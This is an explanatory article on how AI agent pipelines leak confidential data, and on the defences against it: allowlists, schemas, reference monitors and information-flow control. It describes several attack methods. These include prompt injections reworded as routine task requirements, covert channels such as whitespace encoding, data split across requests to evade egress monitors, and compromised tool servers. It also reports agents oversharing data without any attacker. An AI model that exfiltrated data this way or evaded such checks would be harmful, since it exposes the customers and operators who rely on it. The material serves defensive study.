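# Data leakage through compromised approved destinations, permissive output schemas and bypass network paths in AI agent pipelines

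## How an AI agent pipeline sends data out

An AI agent pipeline is a language model together with the software that feeds it data, runs its tool calls and delivers its outputs. Such pipelines answer customers, write software and search internal documents for companies, so they handle a lot of data that outsiders should not see. Data leakage happens when some of that data reaches a person or system with no right to it. The usual defence is to let the pipeline contact only a short list of services and to require its messages to fit a fixed format.

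Restricting where a pipeline can send data and in what format helps, but the pipeline can still leak even when the model does everything its operators want. An attacker may compromise an approved service, the output format may have room for a secret, or some traffic may take a route that no check covers.

Data leakage is a more serious problem for agents than for chatbots. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) describes agents as language models that plan, call tools, read untrusted data and act on the results. Most useful actions involve sending data somewhere, whereas a chatbot returns its text to the user.

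### One request, from the inbox to the network

Suppose a home internet provider uses an agent for customer support. The agent reads customer records, which hold names, addresses, payment history and internal notes. It emails customers through a tool server, a program that carries out an agent's tool calls. It also writes a status to a ticket system, which an outside vendor hosts and contractors read to plan their day. A customer complains that a refund has not arrived.

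The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of the tools. It sends this prompt to the model provider, usually a different company. The model returns a request for the customer's record. The harness fetches the record and sends a second, longer prompt that includes it. Confidential data has now left the company's network, before the agent has sent any email or updated a ticket.

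Next the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. Many pipelines write and deliver these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to tools. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Under the current specification, a server first lists its tools, each with a name, description and schema for the arguments (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The harness then sends the server a call with the tool's name and the arguments the model chose.

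An output schema declares the fields, types and permitted values of a model's output or tool call. The ticket tool might accept only a ticket number and one of `open`, `waiting`, `escalated` or `resolved`. The naming can be confusing because MCP labels its schemas from the server's side. Its `inputSchema` limits what the agent sends, and its `outputSchema` describes the results the server returns.

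The call is still only text when a mediator inspects it and allows or refuses it. Most mediators use an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuse calls to any other. The support agent's allowlist contains the email tool server and the ticket system. An approved destination is any host, service or account to which the pipeline may send data. The model provider is therefore one too, although this company's mediator inspects only tool calls, not the prompts sent to the provider.

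*The Framing Gap* (2026) describes a simple mediator that enforces one rule, that a confidential value may leave only to a trusted host. When the agent tries to post data, the mediator searches the arguments for the secret and compares the destination host with the trusted one. It refuses the request if the secret is present and the hosts don't match. It also redacts the secret if it appears in the agent's message. The paper reports results across six models but notes that they prove little, because on plain-text attacks the rule is the inverse of the paper's own definition of a leak. The mediator lets a secret through to the trusted host, as the rule intends, but it would also let through a secret in a form that the text search does not match.

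Checking each call separately can also miss a leak that shows only in the sequence of calls. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a confidential quarterly document and draft a message about it. The user is allowed to read the document, and the agent is allowed to summarise, draft and send. If an attack or a wrong setting sends the draft to an outside address, confidential material leaks even though every step was permitted. The paper's remedy is to track the session and remove the agent's ability to send before it reaches that step. This remedy would not work unchanged for the support agent, whose job is to read a record and then email somebody outside the company.

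The mediator's position also determines how much it can check. The newest version of MCP copies each tool's name into a header outside the message body, which Model Context Protocol presents as a convenience because a gateway can authorise calls without opening the body. A gateway that reads only the headers can distinguish an email from a ticket update but cannot check what the email contains. The specification also requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but by then the receiver already has any confidential data in them. To avoid exfiltration, Model Context Protocol advises clients to show tool inputs to the user before the call. This is sensible when a user is present, but it helps little when an agent answers email unattended.

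Once the mediator allows the call, the tool server runs it, using its own account to contact an email service and send the data over the network. If the agent also runs code, such as a script that adds up three months of payments, the harness executes it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the machine and only the network access the operator grants.

The result of the call then goes back into the prompt, and the cycle starts again. The customer's message, the tool results and any web page the agent opens all reach the model in the same stream as the company's own instructions. Outsiders can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in that material so that the model treats it as an instruction. Allowlists and schemas are appealing largely because they are supposed to work regardless of what the model reads or writes.

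### Everything that leaves

The email and the ticket status are the outputs the company intended. A fuller list of the outputs from that morning follows.

| What goes out | Who receives it | Does the check on tool calls cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, with the customer's message, the record and earlier tool results | The model provider, and any intermediary on the way | No |
| Recipient, subject and body of the email | The tool server, the email service behind it, the customer | Yes, as far as the tool server |
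| Ticket number and status | The vendor's ticket system and the contractors | Yes, as far as the ticket system |
| Answers to a tool server's follow-up questions | The tool server | Only if the mediator inspects repeated calls too |
| Headers and client details on each request | The tool server and the proxies in between | Only if the check comes after the client adds them |
| Logs and traces | The logging service and whoever debugs the agent | No |
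| Name lookups | A resolver, and often the name servers of the domain | No |
| Requests from code in the sandbox, such as package downloads | Any host the sandbox can reach | No |

LLM API routers and hosted logging services are easy to overlook as destinations for data. Some companies reach their model provider through a router, an intermediary that forwards an agent's requests and sees them unencrypted, so two outside firms receive every prompt. Logs often hold the fullest copy of the data because developers want the whole prompt when something goes wrong. A hosted logging service may therefore hold the customer's payment history even though neither the email nor the ticket mentioned it.

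The follow-up questions come from a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server may answer a call by requesting more input, such as a missing username, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. The receiver can therefore prompt the pipeline to send data that nobody planned to send. A tool's developer can also mark an argument so that the client copies its value into a header, where load balancers and proxies can read it. The MCP specification warns developers not to do this with passwords, keys or personal data, but the choice is the developer's, and the company whose data is at stake may never check how the arguments are marked.

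Before almost every connection, a machine must look up the host's numeric address. It sends the host's name to a resolver, which may pass the query on to servers that the domain's owner controls. If a firewall then blocks the connection, the name has already been sent.

Pipelines with several agents have even more channels through which data can leak. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, tests for leaks through the final answer and six other channels, including messages between agents, tool inputs, shared memory, logs and files. A company that checks only the final answer leaves the other six unchecked.

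### The containment argument

An operator who has set up a mediator, an allowlist and an output schema can argue roughly as follows.

1. Every outgoing path passes the mediator.
2. The mediator admits only approved destinations.
3. Those destinations reveal what they receive only to authorised readers.
4. The output schema limits content to what the task needs.

Therefore confidential data does not leak.

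None of the argument's premises concern the model, so if they hold, the conclusion holds whether the model is honest, confused or controlled by an attacker. This is why the argument appeals to engineers who have given up on making models immune to injection.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on each other. An authorised reader is a person or system entitled to see a given piece of data, whichever destination it reaches. The contractors, for example, may read ticket statuses but not payment histories. Premise 3 therefore holds for the ticket system only as long as that system receives nothing but statuses, which premise 4 is supposed to guarantee.

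Premise 2 can fail because of a fixable bug in the mediator, for example in the code that compares host names. The other premises can be false even when the mediator works correctly.

An AI agent can send data out through its network requests as well as through the text it writes to customers, so a company that checks only the text can miss a leak. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that agents' network requests carried data away while their visible answers looked harmless, and that most of the successful attacks got past checks on the answer. Checking the network traffic itself addresses this problem, but the paper also found that data split across several requests can get past a check that inspects each request alone.

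An approved destination can start leaking data when its operator changes. For example, the firm that runs an email tool server might be sold, and the new owner's first update might save a copy of every message. The agent would still send the right email to the right customer through a host on the allowlist, so nothing in the records of the company using the agent would look odd. But the new owner would have the customer's name, address and refund amount. The company approved the host on the assumption that the same people would keep running it. It can review each update before accepting it and send the server less data, but it cannot detect the copying by inspecting its own traffic.

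Premise 4 can fail without an attacker. Suppose the ticket tool accepts an optional comment of any length besides the status, and the agent uses it to explain that the refund is on hold because the account is under a fraud review. The call is valid and the destination is approved, but the contractors have learned about a review they don't need to know about. *AgentLeak* illustrates the right standard, which is to share only what the task requires, with a scheduling agent that needs a patient's name and appointment preferences but not the diagnosis. Deleting the comment field would fix the leak but make the ticket less informative.

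### Confinement, mediation and noninterference

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak is worse than a wrong answer because the customer can see the wrong answer, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information.

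Lampson sorted the ways a program could get data out into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that the program can write to and an outsider can later read, such as a file; the support agent's logs would qualify. Legitimate channels are messages that the program has to send anyway. Covert channels are things not intended to carry information at all. Lampson's example was the load on the machine, which a program can raise and lower in a pattern that another program observes. The timing of an agent's requests or the order of fields in a message could carry data in the same way.

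According to *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), ordinary content filters and data-loss scanners test whether an output is forbidden or contains a known secret. They do not test whether an innocent-looking output carries hidden data, so a key encoded in the whitespace of an email gets through both.

The legitimate channel in Lampson's list was the bill. The program must charge for its work and its owner must see the charge, so the program can encode data in the amount. If the customer restricts the form of the bill, the leak shrinks to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would be much harder. A support agent can leak data through the ticket status in the same way. With four permitted words, the status can convey at most two bits per update, but one bit is enough to reveal whether an account is under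 a fraud review. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that even such a small leak may matter, because agents that coordinate can use it to send the most important fact, so limiting the amount of information does not limit the harm.

Lampson also proposed rules, two of which apply directly to agents. The transitivity rule requires that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. The company cannot confine an email service on somebody else's machines, so under this rule it has to trust the service, as premise 3 assumes. The masking rule requires that the caller, not the confined program, determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the ticket, this would mean that ordinary code sets the status from the payment system, without any input from the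 model. That would remove some of the reason for having an agent. Lampson offered a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, which was to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

Premise 1 comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. It described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

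Anderson then applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, even while acting for a user. The system therefore did not always invoke the check. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, which was too long for anyone to test completely.

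The support agent's harness has the same problem because it sends prompts and writes logs without going through the mediator. Either that traffic has to go through the mediator, or the harness counts as part of the security mechanism, along with its logging library and everything else it loads. In the second case, the harness must also be small and tamper-proof, and few harnesses meet those requirements.

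Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second of Anderson's requirements into a general principle, complete mediation: the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed. An allowlist is a remembered result of this kind, because somebody judged the email service trustworthy when they added it, and the pipeline has relied on that judgment for every email since.

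Neither a reference monitor nor complete mediation controls what a recipient does with data after receiving it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated this as a separate and harder goal. Their example was income information released to a tax adviser, who should not be able to pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that the few computer systems with such controls were incomplete. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between deciding who gets access and governing where data may flow after access. Information-flow control is the main attempt to govern that flow. It labels data with who may read it and enforces the labels on every action.

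*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives an exact definition of "does not leak", called noninterference. It models a system as a machine that accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. According to SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer developed the theory, it later provided the formal basis for military multilevel security policies.

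In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of commands, each tagged with the user who gave it. Let *w* − *G* be the same sequence after striking out every command from group *G*, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees once the sequence has run. Then *G* does not interfere with a second group *H* if

view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* − *G*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*. Let *G* be the billing staff who write the customer records and *H* the contractors who read tickets. Run the day as it happened, then run it again without anything the billing staff did. If a contractor's screen differs in any respect between the two runs, information got through. The definition does not care how it got through, so it catches covert channels along with everything else, provided the model of the system includes what the contractor can observe.

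The support agent fails this test on its first ticket, as any useful agent would, because `resolved` depends on the refund information in the record. Goguen and Meseguer proposed a weaker policy for such cases, called channel control, under which two groups may communicate only through a stated set of commands and all other commands must be noninterfering. Premises 1 and 2 form such a policy, with messages to approved destinations as the permitted commands. Garby and Gordon have since proved a noninterference theorem, with computer-checked proofs, for a formal language in which agents run.

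Channel control doesn't limit what the permitted commands carry, so premises 3 and 4 have to provide that limit. Goguen and Meseguer also left inference out of their theory. Inference here means using information someone is allowed to know to work out information they are not. For example, a contractor who sees one customer's refund ticket stay at `escalated` for three weeks, while the others close in a day, can draw a conclusion about that customer from the statuses alone.

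## Why a well-behaved model does not prevent every leak

The containment argument does not depend on how the model behaves. An operator could instead trust a well-behaved model not to leak data and place few restrictions on it. Whether this works depends on what "well-behaved" means. It could mean that the model has no aim to leak data, that it follows its operator's instructions, or that it is not deceived by text that outsiders plant. A model may have one of these properties without the others, and each prevents different leaks.

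### Three meanings of good behaviour

A support agent with no aim to leak will not, on its own initiative, encode a payment history in the timing of its ticket updates. Lampson's borrowed program was dangerous because it might secretly work for its owner, and a model with no such aim does not pose that danger. But the agent may still carelessly mention the fraud review in a ticket comment while trying to help.

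An agent that follows instructions would leave the review out if the company had told it to, so obedience prevents leaks that the company foresaw and clearly forbade. General instructions seem less effective. In one of the tests in *AgentLeak*, prompting the agents to respect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages between agents and in shared memory fell only from 31% to 29%.

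Instructions can also cause a leak, in which case a more obedient model would do no better. *AgentLeak* includes a portfolio-management application with deliberate flaws, including an instruction to check clients' bank account numbers with a calculator tool. Four of the five models tested, each run once, passed client data to a tool.

An injection-resistant agent, meaning one that isn't deceived by planted text, would ignore a disguised request for somebody else's address in a customer's message. The other two properties don't guarantee this, because an agent with no aim to leak may still mistake the request for part of its instructions. But injection resistance only prevents leaks that begin with planted text, and the comment about the fraud review can cause a leak without any outsider being involved.

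### How much leaks without an attacker

Each scenario in *AgentLeak* (February 2026) gives the agents a store of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three, as decided by domain experts. A channel counts as leaking if any other field appears in it, verbatim or paraphrased. *AgentLeak* ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a sample of 100 scenarios and examined the tool inputs and logs. The answers to users leaked almost nothing, but the agents sent sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the logs leaked even more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked through tool inputs in 74% of scenarios and through logs in 85%, because the logs captured its reasoning, including data it then withheld.

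In the main experiment's 4,979 runs, however, 27.2% of final answers leaked, as did 68.8% of messages between agents. Attackers made almost no difference to these figures. In the half of the scenarios with no attacker, messages leaked 69.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. The paper reports elsewhere that attacks roughly doubled the rate, but that result comes from comparing the main experiment with a smaller, separate test.

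Another experiment found very little leakage without an attacker. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal exposure, the private data a pipeline selects and uses, from external leakage, the private data an outsider can recover from what they can see. The researchers built a small workflow in which the attacker could see either the tool's arguments or its echoed results. With prompts designed to extract data, GPT-4o's tool arguments revealed at least one private item in 99% of trials. When the researchers removed the explicit extraction cues but kept the task structure, that figure fell to zero, and none of the five models tested exceeded 7% on either channel.

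The difference probably comes from the tasks. An *AgentLeak* agent has to pass on part of a record to do its job, but most of the record is off limits, so it has many chances to include too much. The prompts that Huang and colleagues cleaned up seem to have given the model little reason to pass on anything private. A company can't estimate its own risk from a figure like 86%. It would have to run its own tasks and check what reaches the tool inputs and logs.

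The software connecting the agents also has a large effect. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 of the *AgentLeak* scenarios on eight orchestration frameworks, which are libraries that pass messages and data between agents, using the same model, prompts and tools. Excluding disclosures that each scenario's policy allowed, the leakage rate was 43.4% for AutoGen and 0.3% for Google's ADK. LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI were also above 20%, and the other four frameworks, including ADK, were below 1%. Tool inputs and outputs leaked most, and final answers leaked much less.

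Garbled values do not explain the gap between the two groups, which remained when Ogundoyin and Ikram counted only exact values. Garbling may still make some of the low rates look better than they are. LlamaIndex, in the low group, reproduced checkable values such as phone numbers correctly only 36% of the time, and a garbled phone number reveals little.

They also compared AutoGen and LangGraph in more detail, using a hierarchy of seven agents and counting how often a private value reached an agent that was not in the original two-agent scenario. When the value had to pass through an intermediate agent, this happened in 2.8% of AutoGen runs and 60.3% of LangGraph runs. A likely reason is that LangGraph keeps shared data that later agents can read, whereas each AutoGen agent has to repeat the value in its own message for the next one to get it. AutoGen leaked more overall but less by this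 route, so the choice of framework affects both where data goes and how much leaks.

### Misbehaviour or poor design

One could blame the model for all these leaks, since a human assistant who sent a customer's whole file to a courier firm would be at fault even if nobody had forbidden it. Failing to recognize sensitive content is a weak excuse, because Ogundoyin and Ikram cite earlier work in which models identified such content correctly 98% of the time yet leaked it in roughly a third of interactions.

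However, the human assistant knows what a courier firm is, while the support agent sees a tool's name, a description and a comment field, and may see nothing to indicate that contractors at other companies read the comments. Some leaks don't involve the model, such as when the harness copies every prompt into a log. If the same model with the same prompts leaks over a hundred times as often in one framework as in another, the model can't be the whole explanation.

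The choice of model still partly explains the leaks. When Ogundoyin and Ikram kept the same framework and changed the model, private values reached the added agents in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, but only 9% to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded structured identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded internal notes 36% of the time and criminal histories 64% of the time. A note about a fraud review is much closer to the data it forwarded more often.

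*AgentLeak* separates a breach of policy, where an agent shares more than the task needs, from a breach of confidentiality, where data reaches somebody unauthorised. Its figures mostly measure breaches of policy. Suppose the support agent passes the full customer record to a second agent, which drafts the email on the company's own machines. Nobody unauthorised has seen the record. If the company then switches to a hosted logging service that stores messages between agents, an outside firm's staff can read those messages. The model has done the same thing in both cases, so it seems odd to say that it misbehaved only in the second. Only the company knows where its messages end up, so unnecessary sharing is mainly a design problem, even if a better model would do less of it.

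The company can put a filter between its agents, though this can lower task success. A prototype in *AgentLeak* masked every field that the receiving channel should not carry, which cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% and task success from 78.6% to 73.9%. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter whose rules also depend on the recipient. It preserved 94.1% of the disclosures that policy allowed, whereas redacting everything sensitive preserved only 20.5%. But 29% of the unauthorised disclosures got through, nearly all because the detector missed the value in the text.

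A simpler fix for the refund case is to keep the fraud note out of the prompt. The harness could fetch only the refund's status and the customer's address, leaving the rest of the record in the database. The agent then could not leak the note, although it would also be unable to explain some delays.

### When planted text deceives the model

None of these repairs deals with an outsider who chooses what the agent should leak. *The Framing Gap*, from August 2026, tested this with an agent that had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret. The policy allowed the agent to send the secret only to one trusted host. The tools were mock-ups that recorded each request without sending it. In every trial the agent was run on a clean page and a poisoned one, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret on the poisoned page but not on the clean one.

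GPT-4o resisted all 200 trials of ten openly worded attacks. The researchers then reworded the same demand to make the secret look like a routine technical requirement of the task, and two of the rewordings succeeded every time. Five of the six models in the study leaked far more under the reworded attacks than under the open ones. The exception, a small Mistral model, had already leaked in 26% of the open-attack trials, and rewording hardly changed that rate.

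The 100% figures depend on exact wording. When the researchers paraphrased the two successful rewordings, average success fell to 52% for one and 14% for the other, and some paraphrases never worked. But an attacker can keep trying, and by the paper's calculation, three paraphrases of the stronger attack would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Finding a new approach that worked was much harder, as thirteen new ones produced no leaks in 130 trials.

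The model's confidentiality policy hardly mattered. Reworded attacks succeeded in 31.9% of trials with the policy and 38.1% without it, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. The model apparently took the planted text for part of the job, rather than weighing the policy against the request and choosing wrongly. A stricter policy, which banned sending the secret on "in any form", stopped all 120 attacks, but when the researchers dropped those words and kept the list of banned actions, the success rate rose to 48.8%. An operator who relies on the model to obey a policy may have to get the wording exactly right.

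The same study tried four of these attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 valid trials leaked. The researchers could not tell why. The product may have used a different model, a filter on web pages or a stricter system prompt. They also tested only its replies, which may be the easiest channel to protect. Results for a bare model can therefore be a poor guide to a product built on it. Even 48 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%.

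Two defences cut the success rate of the reworded attacks to 0% on another model, a small Llama. One was a destination allowlist. The other split the agent into a planner, which wrote the tool calls but never read the page, and a reader, which summarised the page but never held the secret. This is one of a wider family of designs for isolating untrusted data. The split agent still produced a good summary in nine of ten test runs. A published method that trains the model to resist planted instructions left the attacks with a success rate of 32.5%.

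The allowlist refuses every destination that would count as a leak, so its perfect score is guaranteed by construction, as is that of the paper's simple mediator. The result carries over to a real pipeline only if the list of destinations is closed and everyone on it is trustworthy. The support agent's email server will deliver to any address, so the agent's list is not closed, even though it looks closed. The secret in the experiment also had no legitimate use, whereas the support agent has to send customers' names and refund amounts to an outside company to do its job.

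### Newer models

Newer models may do better than these, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and developers have since put a lot of work into injection resistance. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), that model fails on about 0.05% of direct attacks. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessors. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

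A current model would probably resist most of the injection wordings that fooled GPT-4o. But the lowest failure rates are for direct attacks. TechRepublic notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeed more often when they arrive through tools and outside content, which is how many of them would reach an agent. The setting can also make a large difference. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time with them.

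A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly, and anybody can write to a support address as often as they like. If every attack had an independent 0.05% chance, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 1,400 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones, so persistence helps less than this calculation suggests. It still helps a lot. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, whereas independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

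A new release is not always better than the last. In November 2026, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's system card as acknowledging regressions in jailbreak resistance, which led the company to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests. This is not direct evidence about injection, because a jailbreak is an attempt by the user to talk the model out of its rules. Still, a company that upgrades its model should test it again.

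Testing cannot prove that a model will never fail. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.05%, a company would need about 6,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the company had thought to try.

### What perfect resistance would leave open

Even if a model did reach zero, the model provider and the logging service would still receive the customer's record. A hostile email tool server could still copy the agent's emails, as postmark-mcp did in 2025 after an update made it send its developer a copy of every message. The comment about the fraud review might still appear in the ticket, since no attacker had to ask for it.

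The scenarios without attackers in *AgentLeak* give some idea of how much unnecessary sharing would remain, although the paper tested models as old as GPT-4o. Newer models were not clearly better in the tests by Ogundoyin and Ikram. GPT-5-mini passed private values to added agents more than twice as often as the older Llama 3.3, while Gemini-3.7-Flash did so about half as often.

Perfect resistance to planted instructions would still be useful, because an attacker could no longer choose which data to take. A hostile email service would receive only the messages the agent would have sent anyway. Without that resistance, an attacker who controls the service and can also plant text for the agent to read may be able to get any record the agent can open.

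## What information-flow control guarantees and what it assumes

An allowlist checks where a message is going but not what data went into it. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling the data. Ordinary code updates the labels as the agent works and checks them against the destination before each tool call. A deceived model can still request a harmful call, but it cannot change the labels.

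### Labels and how they combine

A confidentiality label records who is allowed to read a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two values, public and secret, and a more useful one lists the authorised readers. An integrity label records who could have influenced the data, usually as trusted or untrusted. For the support agent, a payment history is secret, and it is trusted because only billing staff write it. A complaint from an unknown address is untrusted, regardless of who is allowed to read it.

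Software that derives new data from old has to combine the labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example with two pieces of data. Users A, B and C may read x, and users B, C and D may read y. A summary of both could reveal either, so only people entitled to read both may see it:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

This rules out A, who may not read y, and D, who may not read x. Integrity labels instead combine by union. If the same two groups could write to x and y, any of the four users may have influenced the summary. Mixing data therefore never adds readers or removes possible writers.

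A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because any word the model writes may depend on any part of the prompt. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next, but it can't do this with a model's output. Suppose the support agent reads a full record and replies only with a refund date. The date probably reveals nothing about the fraud review in the same record, but the software can't verify that. The model could paraphrase the note about the review, or hint at it by being unusually vague about the date. Assuming that the output draws on everything is safe, though the assumption will often be wrong. Costa and colleagues mention a looser method, which they did not use in their own system. It finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone, so the new response needs only their labels.

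The cautious rule leads to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, where every label ends up covering everything and the labels become useless. With reader sets, each new document can only remove readers. A support agent that has read a customer's record, an internal note and a colleague's email may end up with text that only one supervisor is allowed to see, so it cannot answer the customer.

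### How FIDES works

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to get useful work done despite this problem. FIDES is a planner, the part of the harness that takes each new message and decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. By default, it treats the operator's and user's messages as trusted and public. Small functions around the tools label each result, either as a whole or field by field. An email's label lists the sender and recipients as its authorised readers.

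When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks whether adding it to the conversation would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If so, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass that name to another tool, and FIDES substitutes the contents just before the call. The conversation keeps its old label because the model has not read the result.

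When a task requires a model to read the hidden text, FIDES can send the text to a second model, which has no tools, and store the answer in another variable with the combined label. This follows Simon Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern. Like the planner and reader in *The Framing Gap*, it separates the model that can act from the one that reads untrusted text. The FIDES planner can also inspect a variable directly, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later calls.

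Before every tool call, FIDES checks a policy. There are two basic ones:

- **Trusted action:** the call may proceed only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of tool or the arguments.
- **Permitted flow:** suppose *S* is the set of people authorised to read an argument, and *R* is the set of people who can read the channel it goes to. The call may proceed only if *R* ⊆ *S*, so that every recipient is entitled to the data.

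Suppose a user asks for a summary of the three newest emails to be sent to a colleague. The planner calls the email tool and gets back a variable. It uses the second model to produce a summary, which is stored in another variable. It then calls the messaging tool with that variable and the colleague's name from the user's request. For this to work, the operator must apply the trusted-action policy to the choice of tool and the recipient, but not to the message text. Instructions hidden in an email can't redirect the message, because the planner never reads the email. They could still make the summary false or empty, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge.

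Under permitted flow alone, planted text can influence what the support agent sends, but the agent can send data only to people entitled to read it. Trusted action alone lets the agent send anything to anyone, as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues accept an outgoing call if it satisfies either policy, because they reason that a release decided in a trusted context is presumably intentional. This is doubtful for an agent that mentions a fraud review in a ticket comment just to be helpful. Since so much data leaks without any attacker, an operator who cares about confidentiality should require permitted flow for every outgoing call. The label on the fraud note would then block the comment, regardless of why the model wrote it.

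### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With suitable policies, no injection succeeded against either planner. So the policy check stops the attacks, and the variables are meant to keep the agent useful while the check is on.

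The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers based their labels on the benchmark's own attacks. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A real operator has no list of attacks to work from and would have to work out which fields an outsider can influence.

The figures for completed tasks are more informative. Under enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. But the basic planner was subject to the same policies and performed badly under them. On the Slack tasks, its completion rate fell from 93% to 20%. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 50% of tasks under enforcement, while the basic planner with no protection completed about 84%.

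The policies should block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up the variables or made unnecessary calls. These errors lowered completion most on the travel tasks, where FIDES completed 41% and the basic planner 73%, though FIDES reached 68% with o1. Better models should therefore recover some of the lost tasks, but not those the policies block.

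In one of the successes, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the agent saw only trusted details such as amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The agent was guessing, but it broke no policy because no untrusted text had influenced its decision.

### CaMeL and later designs

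CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies the dual-LLM pattern more strictly. A trusted model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy for each tool. Planted text cannot add a step, because the program is already finished. However, the plan also cannot depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL cannot read a to-do list and then do whatever is on it, whereas FIDES can inspect the list and accept the more restrictive label.

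The two systems also differ in what an operator has to get right. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple label comparison cannot. But CaMeL's guarantee depends on somebody writing each tool's policy correctly, rather than on one rule for all flows.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Some newer designs lose less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which the model writes small Haskell programs, and Haskell's type checker and an existing label library enforce the policies. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the agent read some data before writing its next program. ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and about 15% more with them off.

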